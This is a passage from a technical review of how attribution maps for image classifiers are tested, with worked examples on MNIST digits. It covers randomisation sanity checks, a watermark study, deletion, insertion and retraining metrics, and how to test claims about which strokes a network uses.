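4. Scramble the next layer down as well, compare again, and continue until the whole network is random.

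A variant scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which shows which layers a map depends on.

In the second test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The labels now have nothing to do with the images, so the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The experimenter then compares this network's maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

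Similar maps count against a method in both tests. Different maps prove little, because a method that returned random numbers would also pass.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test on every network and dataset, because their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

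Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird was still recognisable in their maps of a photograph after several blocks of layers were randomised. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high when calculated from absolute values, but when calculated from signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### The same tests on digits

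The MNIST experiments used a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy and a fully connected one with 98.7%. For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues show maps of a "0". When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, many signs had changed, but the 0 was still clearly visible. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

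These two methods multiply by the input, so with a black baseline the background gets zero from any network. This is enough to make unrelated maps look alike. Suppose a share $q$ of the pixels is fully white, the rest are black, and two networks have completely unrelated gradients. In both maps, every ink pixel then has a larger absolute value than every background pixel, and the rank correlation of the absolute values is

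$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{q^2}{3(1-q)}}.$$

For $q = 0.2$, roughly the share of pixels with ink in an MNIST image, this is 0.98. If the gradients are positive as often as negative, the correlation is 0 when the signs are kept. So on digits it is better to keep the signs and compare the maps only where there is ink.

Plain gradients can trace edges too, even though they don't multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one small filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. In a one-row example, each unit outputs $\text{ReLU}(2x_j - x_{j+1})$, and the row contains a stroke of brightness 1 on a background of 0.2. In flat areas every unit is on, and each pixel has a gradient of $2 - 1 = 1$. The unit at the left edge of the stroke receives $2(0.2) - 1 = -0.6$, so it is off. This changes the gradient to −1 for the last background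 pixel and to 2 for the first stroke pixel. The map is therefore flat except at that edge, even though the filter is untrained.

### How the similarity measure changes the verdict

Sundararajan and Taly replied that integrated gradients passes the weight test if its attributions keep their signs. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept this and also object that the test gives noisy maps better scores.

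Their argument concerns the structural similarity index, which compares two maps window by window. One of its factors is, apart from a small constant, $\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$, where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of maps $A$ and $B$ within a window and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances. If a method's map has a variance of 1 and doesn't change when the network is scrambled, the factor is 1 and the method fails the test. A second method might produce the same maps with independent noise of variance 3 added to each. The covariance is still 1, but both variances are 4, so the factor falls to 0.25. The second method looks far more sensitive to the network only because its maps are noisier. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so maps based on them can look sensitive for the same reason.

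Other measures err in the opposite direction. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map that kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after complete scrambling, even though the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and vary little. If the values have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of $1/(1 + 0.2^2) \approx 0.96$.

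*Playing the network backward* (2026) found a similar split between measures for LIME and KernelSHAP. A measure based on edge directions stayed at about 0.86 on two networks, while the rank correlation was low. LIME and KernelSHAP each assign one value to each image region. An algorithm draws these regions from the image alone, so scrambling the network does not change their borders.

Reporting several measures is safer. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports three for a method whose maps resemble an edge detector's output. On 100 photographs, completely scrambling the weights reduced the correlation to 0.278, the cosine similarity to 0.357 and the overlap of the selected regions to 0.042. The method clearly depends on the weights, although the correlation suggests that the picture still contributes something.

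### What scrambling from the top leaves in place

When only a network's upper layers are randomized, its lower layers are still trained. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the random layers above can't respond to it either, so a correct map must leave the patch blank both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues show that strong signals also tend to survive. In one example, equal numbers of strong and weak units connect to the next layer with random weights, and the strong units are ten times as active. When the strong units' total contribution is positive, the weak units' total exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

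In a ResNet-34, scrambling one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed that layer through shortcut connections. A faithful map should therefore change little when that layer is scrambled.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions of photographs that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better on this test than the gradient methods. They conclude that the scrambling test can show whether a method depends on the weights at all but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. Their argument about trained lower layers doesn't account for guided backpropagation's failure, because its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random.

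### Why digits are a difficult case

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. Similar maps could then be correct for both.

They designed tasks in which the two networks ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. On an intact digit, its guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients each highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

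This shows that guided backpropagation's maps depend somewhat on the network, at least in the few examples they print. It doesn't show that the method can pick out the right stroke within a digit, which is a much finer distinction. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully run scrambling test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

### The revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT makes maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of each image and averages them before comparing. It also scrambles the network from the bottom up. If the noise were independent between copies, averaging would reduce the noise variance in the example above from 3 to 0.06, and the similarity factor would return to 0.94. On photographs, the gradient methods did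 look less sensitive to the network under this version, but the largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network is scrambled:

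$$q = \frac{\xi_{\text{scrambled}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

The reasoning is that a random network's map should be more disordered. Hedström and colleagues tried this on ten methods, in experiments that included a LeNet trained on MNIST. But the measure ignores position. If scrambling moved all the attribution from a digit's left stroke to an equally large right stroke, the histogram would stay the same and $q$ would be 0, even though the map had changed completely.

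Researchers still have trouble applying the new versions. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) runs all three tests on Grad-CAM, reports values at or near zero throughout, and concludes that the tests are unsuitable for that method. It also treats a lower Efficient MPRT score as better, whereas Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to score above zero.

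### A watermark on cats and dogs

In a well-known success for attribution, an LRP map highlighted a photographer's watermark in a picture of a horse, and the watermark turned out to be linked to the class. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind *XAI-TRIS*, investigated whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made three training sets. In the class-linked set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a pale, translucent watermark over part of the image. In the balanced set, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in the unmarked set none did. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set and tested every network on all three kinds of data. The results below are areas under the ROC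 curve for telling dogs from cats, times 100.

| Training images | Class-linked test | Balanced test | Unmarked test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Unmarked | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on class-linked images clearly used the watermark, because their result fell by 13 points when it stopped predicting the class.

Clark and colleagues then made maps of every test picture with and without the watermark. They took absolute values and divided the average attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. The watermark has 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to a mass accuracy of 24%. The table gives the average ratio for pictures with the watermark:

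| Map | Trained on class-linked images | Trained on balanced images | Trained on unmarked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Raw image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Deconvolution is the DeconvNet method mentioned earlier. Gradient SHAP is closely related to integrated gradients, and LRP-αβ is a version of LRP that weights positive and negative contributions differently. The last two rows don't involve a network, so they are the same in every column. Without the watermark, the same pixels had ratios of about 1.0 to 1.2. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

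The watermark received roughly twice the average attribution regardless of what the network had learned about it. Its presence in the picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class or been balanced during training explained only 2% or 3%.

The second figure is low partly because it includes the pictures without a watermark, where the networks' maps hardly differed. A rough recalculation for watermarked pictures alone, using the printed means and standard errors, gives about 11% for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ, which is still a weak signal. The 2% and 3% also leave out the networks trained on unmarked images. With those included, the kind of training explained between 8% and 31%.

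### Inverting the colours

The watermark is both bright and full of edges. To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same pictures with the pixel values reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The new networks did about as well as the earlier ones, and the absolute output of the Laplace filter was unchanged.

The maps changed. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermarked area now got less attribution than the same area without the watermark. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the networks trained on class-linked or balanced images, but no visible shift for those trained on unmarked images. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked area more attribution. Clark and colleagues infer that most of the methods follow raw pixel values more than edges.

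The baseline offers a simpler explanation of the reversal. They used zeros for Gradient SHAP and left integrated gradients at its software's default, which is also zero. Reversing the numbers therefore changed the baseline from black to white. Their watermark turns a pixel of brightness $x$ into $1 - w(1 - x)$, with $w$ between 0.2 and 0.4. For $x = 0.4$ and $w = 0.3$:

| Baseline | Distance from baseline without the watermark | Distance with the watermark |
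|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| White | 0.60 | 0.18 |

If the average gradient stays the same, the watermark doubles the pixel's integrated gradients attribution in the first case and cuts it by 70% in the second, and both maps can be correct. It fits this pattern that LRP-ε also multiplies by the input, while deconvolution doesn't. LRP-αβ also uses the input values, so something else must explain why it doesn't reverse.

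A second study changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles with colour stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-linked version, Clark and colleagues darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on those pictures scored 96.8 on similar ones but 64.3 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Every method except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more attribution in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network was trained. The baseline probably contributes here too, because average lightness was about ⅓ in the darkened pictures and ⅔ in the lightened ones, which doubled the distance from zero.

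Deconvolution maps, by contrast, gave extra attribution to lightness in both darkened and lightened pictures, but only for networks that had learned to use lightness.

### Did the networks respond to the watermark?

Clark and colleagues' results show that the size of the attribution on the watermark barely indicates whether the watermark predicted the class. This is a narrower finding than their conclusion that the attributions are "largely independent of the actual model".

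The networks trained on unmarked images had the highest ratios, but they also performed worse when the watermark appeared, falling from 89.8 on unmarked pictures to 87.1 on the balanced test and 84.7 on the class-linked one. Most watermarked pictures in the class-linked test were dogs, so a watermark that raised the "dog" score should have improved the result. The drop suggests that the watermark often pushed the scores towards "cat". If so, a map that gives the watermark a lot of attribution reflects the network and not just the picture, even though the network never learned anything about watermarks.

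If the gradients were equally strong everywhere, an integrated gradients map in absolute value would match the raw image, which has a ratio of 1.4. The maps from networks trained on unmarked images had a ratio of 2.4, so those networks' gradients must have been stronger on the watermark. This could be a learned response or the edge effect that even random filters show.

Taking absolute values may also have hidden a difference between the other two kinds of network. Suppose four watermark pixels each get an attribution of +1 from a network that treats the watermark as evidence for "dog", and get +1, −1, +1 and −1 from one that doesn't. The average absolute value is 1 for both networks, but the signed total is 4 for the first and 0 for the second.

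The missing measurement is the change in the score when the watermark is added to a picture:

$$\Delta S = S(x_{\text{marked}}) - S(x)$$

If a map only copies the picture, the attribution on the watermark should rise by about the same amount whether the score changes by $\Delta S = 0.1$ or by 5, and scrambled networks should show a similar rise. If the map reflects the network's response, the rise should be larger where the score changes more. Completeness gives a further check for integrated gradients, because the signed difference between the two pictures' maps must sum to $\Delta S$ if both use the same baseline.

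Clark and colleagues had the paired pictures and the trained networks, but they don't report score changes for individual pictures or maps from scrambled networks. A $\Delta S$ near zero wouldn't always mean that the watermark had no effect, since the bright letters could raise the score while hiding the fur beneath them lowers it. Adding the watermark piece by piece would reveal such cancelling.

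The practical warning holds even if every map was correct. Someone looking for shortcuts would have seen the watermark highlighted in all three kinds of network and wrongly suspected the two that had never learned to use it as a clue.

### The minimum controls

Four controls detect most of these failures. Each is scored with the same metric as the map under test, such as mass accuracy on a planted stroke.

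| Control | How to make it | What a similar result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Edge filter | Apply a Laplace filter to the image and take absolute values | The map may only trace outlines |
| Raw image | Use each pixel's distance from the baseline | The map may only show where the ink is |
| Scrambled network | Randomise every layer, with several random seeds | The map may come from the picture and the network's design |
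| Network trained without the feature | Keep the design and the other training data the same | The map may not depend on having learned the feature |

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasting networks, has a good scheme for comparing a trained network with scrambled ones. It scrambles the network using five random seeds, then compares the trained network's map with the scrambled networks' maps and with the input. It also compares the scrambled networks' maps with each other and with the input, which shows how much similarity to expect when nothing has been learned.

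Suppose integrated gradients puts 35% of its attribution on a planted stroke that makes up 20 of an image's 120 white pixels. A random map would put under 3% there, but the raw image puts 17%, the edge filter 22%, and the scrambled networks an average of 18%. The trained weights then account for about 17 points of the 35%. If the map for a network trained without the stroke also puts 30% there, most of those 17 points don't come from having learned that the stroke predicts the label. Before calling that 30% an error, one should erase the stroke and check whether that network's output changes too.

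## Checking a map by deleting pixels when no answer is known

An ordinary handwritten 8 has no planted feature, so its attribution map can't be checked against a known answer. The usual substitute is to delete the pixels the map ranks highest and measure how fast the classifier's score falls.

### Deletion and insertion curves

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Choose a replacement value, such as black.
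3. Replace the pixels in that order, a few at a time, and run the network after each step.
4. Plot the score against the number of pixels removed. This is the deletion curve.
5. Repeat with the pixels in random order, and again with the lowest-ranked pixels first.

An insertion curve starts from an image in which every pixel has been replaced and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The area under each curve is its usual summary. Suppose the score for "3" is 9 on the intact image and −1 once all the ink is gone:

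| Order of removal | 0% of ink gone | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Random | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | −1 | 0.63 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8 | −1 | 0.90 |

The areas use scores rescaled so that 9 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 0. In the last row, the score rises at first because the lowest-ranked pixels were evidence against a 3. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) scales its curves in the same way and gets values above 1 for the same reason.

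Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, provided the replacement is the same. *READ* (2026) therefore reports only one of the two. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) point out that the insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 when the replacement is the same, but their formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. The areas don't follow this rule for the ordinary deletion curve, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first. The replacements usually differ too, with zeros for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion.

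A random removal order is too easy to beat on digit images. If 120 of the 784 pixels contain ink and removed pixels are replaced with black, 120 random removals erase only about 18 ink pixels. Using the image itself as the map, and so removing the brightest pixels first, erases all 120. A fairer test randomizes the order of the ink pixels alone and includes the raw image as a comparison map.

### Two maps of a zero

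Ancona and colleagues used deletion to compare two maps of a "0" from a convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid units. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty centre, but one-pixel occlusion didn't. A person might prefer the first map because an empty centre is a good sign of a zero.

When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time, removing the pixels ranked highest by occlusion lowered the classifier's score faster at first. After about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients had lowered it more. They conclude that occlusion better describes the effect of each pixel alone, while integrated gradients better captures the effect of many pixels together.

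Pixel values ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the stroke, while the baseline and the replacement value were both 0, which is mid-grey. Removing a centre pixel therefore meant painting it grey, and removing a stroke pixel only dimmed it halfway to black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients would have given the centre an attribution of exactly zero.

A small invented score shows how the two curves can cross:

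$$S = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{12} s_i \;-\; \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{40} g_j - 14\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 for an intact stroke pixel and 0 for a removed one, and $g_j$ is 0 for an empty centre pixel and 1 for one painted grey. The first 14 grey pixels in the centre don't affect the network's score, and each additional one lowers it by one point. Occlusion gives each stroke pixel 0.5 and each centre pixel 0. Integrated gradients gives each stroke pixel 0.5 and each centre pixel 0.65, so it ranks the centre first.

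| Pixels removed | Drop in score, occlusion's order | Drop in score, integrated gradients' order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | 10 | 16 |

Neither map contains an error, but stopping after 20 deleted pixels would favor occlusion's map, while deleting all 52 would favor the other. The whole curve is therefore more informative than a single area under it.

### Sensitivity-n

To test this difference systematically, Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A map has it if, for every set $T$ of $n$ pixels, the attributions in the set add up to the drop in score when the whole set is removed:

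$$\sum_{i \in T} R_i = S(x) - S(x_{[T = b]})$$

One-pixel occlusion satisfies this property for $n = 1$ by construction. When $n$ is the total number of pixels, the property is the same as completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies.

The two-stroke functions show that no map can satisfy it for every $n$, because a single number per stroke can't represent how the strokes interact. For $n = 1$, each stroke's attribution must equal its occlusion value, which is 0 under $\min(1, a+b)$ and 1 under $\max(0, a+b-1)$. The two attributions therefore add up to 0 under the first function and 2 under the second, but for $n = 2$ they must add up to 1 under both.

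Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare all satisfy the property for every $n$ only if the network behaves linearly. But occlusion and integrated gradients also satisfy it when the score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, such as $x_1^2 + x_2^2$.

Since exact agreement is impossible, the researchers measured how close each method came. For each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of pixels per image, correlated the summed attributions with the drops in score, and averaged the correlations over a thousand images. They did this for eight MNIST networks with accuracies between 97.9% and 99.1%. Four were convolutional and four had only dense layers.

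Occlusion's correlation was perfect for single pixels and fell steadily as the sets of pixels grew, though it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets on simple networks. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important pixels, and integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for effects that involve many pixels at once.

A correlation doesn't check the sizes of the attributions, because multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged. The test also provides little evidence about how a network responds when a whole stroke disappears, because a random set of half the pixels contains all of a given ten-pixel stroke less than once in a thousand draws.

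### The trouble with half-erased images

As with occlusion patches, the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A network of the same design trained on altered photographs got 63.53% of the altered ones right, so most of the information had survived but the original network couldn't use it.

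The best order for deleting pixels can depend on the replacement value. For a linear score, replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - r)$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight and $x_i$ is its original value. For example, if $S = 2x_1 + 4x_2$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, replacing the pixels with black ($r = 0$) lowers the score by 2 and 2.4 respectively, so pixel 2 should be deleted first. Replacing them with mid-grey ($r = 0.5$) lowers it by 1 and 0.4, so pixel 1 should be deleted first. Integrated gradients gets the order right in both cases if its baseline equals the replacement value, so a deletion test favours maps whose baseline matches the replacement value it uses.

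Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in photograph classifiers. They compared over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs, and the deletion ranking changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion rankings were steadier, but for a poor reason. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from images very unlike the training data. Maps scored well if the pixels they ranked highest quickly made the image more like the training data.

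In their tests, replacements that removed more information produced stranger images, and none of the common ones did well at both removing information and keeping the image realistic.

Digits have a further trap, which appears in the MNIST results of Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*. They ranked pixels by the signed gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and replaced them with the average brightness of the dataset. The table gives the accuracy of a ten-digit network that scores 99.0% on intact images:

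| Pixels removed | Random order | Lowest-ranked first | Highest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 58.5% |
| 50% | 73.0% | 97.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 89.2% | 22.4% |

These gaps would make almost any map look excellent, but the loss depends on the true label, so the experimenter used that label to decide which pixels to keep. This probably explains why removing 10% of the pixels made the network more accurate than it was on intact images.

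In a version with only the digits 0 and 1, Subramanian and colleagues kept two of the 784 pixels and set the rest to average brightness, and the network still got 99.5% right. When they set the rest to black instead, accuracy fell to 78.7%. To avoid leaking the label, one should rank pixels by the score of the class the network predicts and plot that score.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove the unfamiliarity by retraining. Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works like this:

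1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better map.
5. Repeat for several shares, with several networks for each.

They deleted 10% to 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each share, on three sets of photographs. Without retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work. With retraining, all three did worse than deleting pixels in random order, at every share. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random order. For a digit classifier that trains in minutes, training the 25 networks per method is practical.

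One objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the maps explain. If the original network uses only one of two identical pixels, the retrained network can learn from the second after the first is deleted, so a correct map can score badly.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, and that testing the removal of many different shares of pixels should reveal redundancy as a sudden fall in accuracy.

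To show the effect of retraining, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs. Only four carried information about the label, but all 16 shared a common noise. They then ranked the twelve uninformative inputs first, as the worst possible map would. The original model quickly lost accuracy as they removed these inputs, but retrained models lost none until all twelve were gone. They conclude that only retraining exposes the bad ranking.

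But the twelve inputs are suppressors. The original model, fitted by least squares, gave them weight because they helped it cancel the shared noise, so it did depend on them. The retrained models cancelled the noise by comparing the four informative inputs with each other. ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model doesn't need the twelve inputs, but this doesn't establish whether the original model used them.

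A retrained network can also learn to use the shape of the deleted area. On MNIST the average colour is dark grey, so if a map ranks all the ink first, replacing those pixels with the average turns a white 3 on black into a dark grey 3. A retrained network could probably classify such digits almost perfectly, and the map would appear to have found nothing. Replacing deleted ink with black avoids this because the ink then matches the background.

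ROAD, a later test, fills in each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds slight noise, which makes the deleted area harder to see. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD because it needs no retraining and creates fewer artefacts than plain deletion.

Both tests favour smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps and ran the tests again. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

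The reason appears to be the shape of the deleted region. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 71.0% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28.2% after one random rectangle of the same total area was removed. The network can use neighbouring pixels to make up for scattered gaps, but not for a missing head. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR10. Accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels ranked by integrated gradients were gone, and smoothing another method's maps made its result as good as the best method's. This bias may partly explain why integrated gradients, which produces speckled maps, did poorly in Hooker and colleagues' tests.

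### Keeping the score by another route

A network may give a partly deleted image the same score as the original but compute that score in a different way. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They built a method that searches directly for the map with the best insertion curve and tested it on two networks, using 3,000 photographs for each.

They then looked for the internal features behind the original prediction. In the last convolutional layers, they switched off channels one at a time (each channel is an array that records where one learned pattern occurs), always choosing the one that lowered the prediction's probability most, until that probability had halved for the intact photograph. They repeated the insertion test with those channels still off and recorded what share of the insertion area remained.

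| Measurement | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion area, best existing method | 0.487 | 0.566 |
| Insertion area, optimised map | 0.729 | 0.849 |
| Share surviving, existing methods | 0.34 to 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| Share surviving, optimised map | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The optimised maps had by far the best insertion curves, but about four fifths of the area under those curves didn't depend on the channels that had supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 barely changed any method's result, so the effect depends on which channels are switched off.

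A second test started from an all-black image, so the method could only choose where to leave it black and where to show the replacement colour. The pattern of the mask alone made VGG16 predict a requested class in 94.7% of trials and ResNet-50 in 97.1%.

This is strong evidence that a high insertion area can come from a misleading map, but not that ordinary maps have the same fault. Without the chosen channels, the intact photographs kept at most half their probability, and the existing methods kept even less of their insertion area. Zhang and McMillan also note that setting channels to zero may itself create unnatural internal states.

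The original black-image test didn't use digits, but it is easy to adapt. The map's top-ranked pixels can be painted black on a mid-grey canvas, without using the digit's own pixel values. If the score for "3" rises, the shape of the mask contributes to the score.

When comparing published results, it also matters whether a method was tuned on the metric. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce maps with good insertion curves. They report that its maps also do well on other measures. Those results are more informative than the insertion curves, which the network was trained to improve.

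### How well the metrics agree

Insertion and deletion can rank methods in opposite ways. In Zhang and McMillan's comparison, integrated gradients had the worst insertion area on both networks (0.098 and 0.154) and the best deletion area (0.039 and 0.065). The optimised map came first on insertion and last on deletion. A likely reason is that deleting scattered pixels badly disrupts a photograph, but inserting them into a blank image doesn't rebuild it. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which explains networks that label image regions, also found that the two metrics ordered methods differently and that insertion tended to favour broader maps.

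A metric may not even agree with itself from one image to the next. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrow a check from psychological testing. They treat each image as a judge who ranks the attribution methods, and measure the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If one of two methods wins on 90 of 100 images, alpha is about 0.64. If it wins on 60, alpha is only 0.04, although the method's average score may still look clearly better. A reliable metric needs high agreement, but high agreement doesn't show that the metric is correct, because it can be wrong in the same way on every image.

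Agreement with known answers is the more important test of a metric, and the evidence on it is discouraging. Average Drop, for example, did worst in Domeniconi and colleagues' comparison with planted shapes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite several studies that found many common metrics unreliable, and a review that counted more than 400 metrics.

Conflicting maps can get similar results. A deletion curve depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, so a map that credits two strokes with 0.9 and 0.1 has the same curve as one that credits them with 0.55 and 0.45.

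### When to run one

A deletion curve is worth running on ordinary digits after a method has passed tests with known answers. It takes few runs of the network, and it can show when deleting a map's top pixels lowers the score no faster than deleting random ink, which is grounds for rejecting the map. It can also test a specific claim, for example that the score for "8" depends more on the left strokes than on other ink. But it can't establish that the attributions have the right sizes, or that the network ignores the pixels ranked last. A small difference in the area under the curve isn't a good reason to prefer one method over another.

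Running the test with two replacement shades guards against the most common mistake, which is crediting the map with an effect of the shade. Suppose blacking out the top 20 ink pixels lowers the score by 6 points, and blacking out 20 random ink pixels lowers it by 2. Mid-grey changes a white pixel half as much as black does, so drops of about 3 and 1 with mid-grey would support the first result. If both drops were 1, the map's advantage would depend on the pixels being fully black, and might come from the way black holes break up the strokes.

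## What attribution shows about the strokes and shapes digit classifiers use

A deletion curve can show that the score for "8" depends on the pixels a map ranks highest. A claim such as "this network tells 8 from 3 by the left-hand strokes" needs more evidence, because it is about a specific part of the digit, a rival class, and 8s in general. Testing it requires changing those strokes and checking whether the scores shift more than they do after similar changes elsewhere.

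### From a map to a claim

The quantity to explain is the difference between the two scores, $D = S_8 - S_3$. It equals $\log(p_8/p_3)$, so the scores of the other eight digits don't affect it.

1. Draw a random sample of 8s from the test set, for example 200, and set half of them aside.
2. For each image in the first half, make a map of $D$ by subtracting the map for "3" from the map for "8".
3. Divide every 8 into the same parts, such as the left and right sides of each loop, and add up the attribution in each part. Averaging pixel by pixel would blur strokes that different writers put in different places.
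4. Write down the claim, the edit that will test it, and the result that would refute it.
5. In the images set aside, erase the strokes named in the claim and record both scores.
6. In the same images, erase connected pieces of other strokes containing the same amount of ink.
7. Do the reverse with 3s. Draw the missing strokes, then draw equally large strokes somewhere else as a control.

A claim about a digit in general needs a random sample. Raskutti and colleagues chose their ten zeros by the network's confidence, which is a good way to compare methods but can't support a claim about all zeros. Step 7 is needed because an attribution map computed with a black baseline leaves the gaps in a 3 blank.

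Suppose $D$ averages 9 on the 100 images set aside, and the edits have these average effects:

| Edit | Change in $S_8$ | Change in $S_3$ | Change in $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase both left strokes | −6.0 | +4.5 | −10.5 |
| Erase both right strokes | −5.5 | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| Erase equal pieces of the top and bottom | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.7 |

The score for "8" alone hardly distinguishes the left side from the right, but the difference between the scores for "8" and "3" does, because erasing the right side leaves a mirror-image 3, which looks like neither digit. If the 7-point gap between the first two rows has a standard deviation of 4 points across images, its standard error is 0.4 points.

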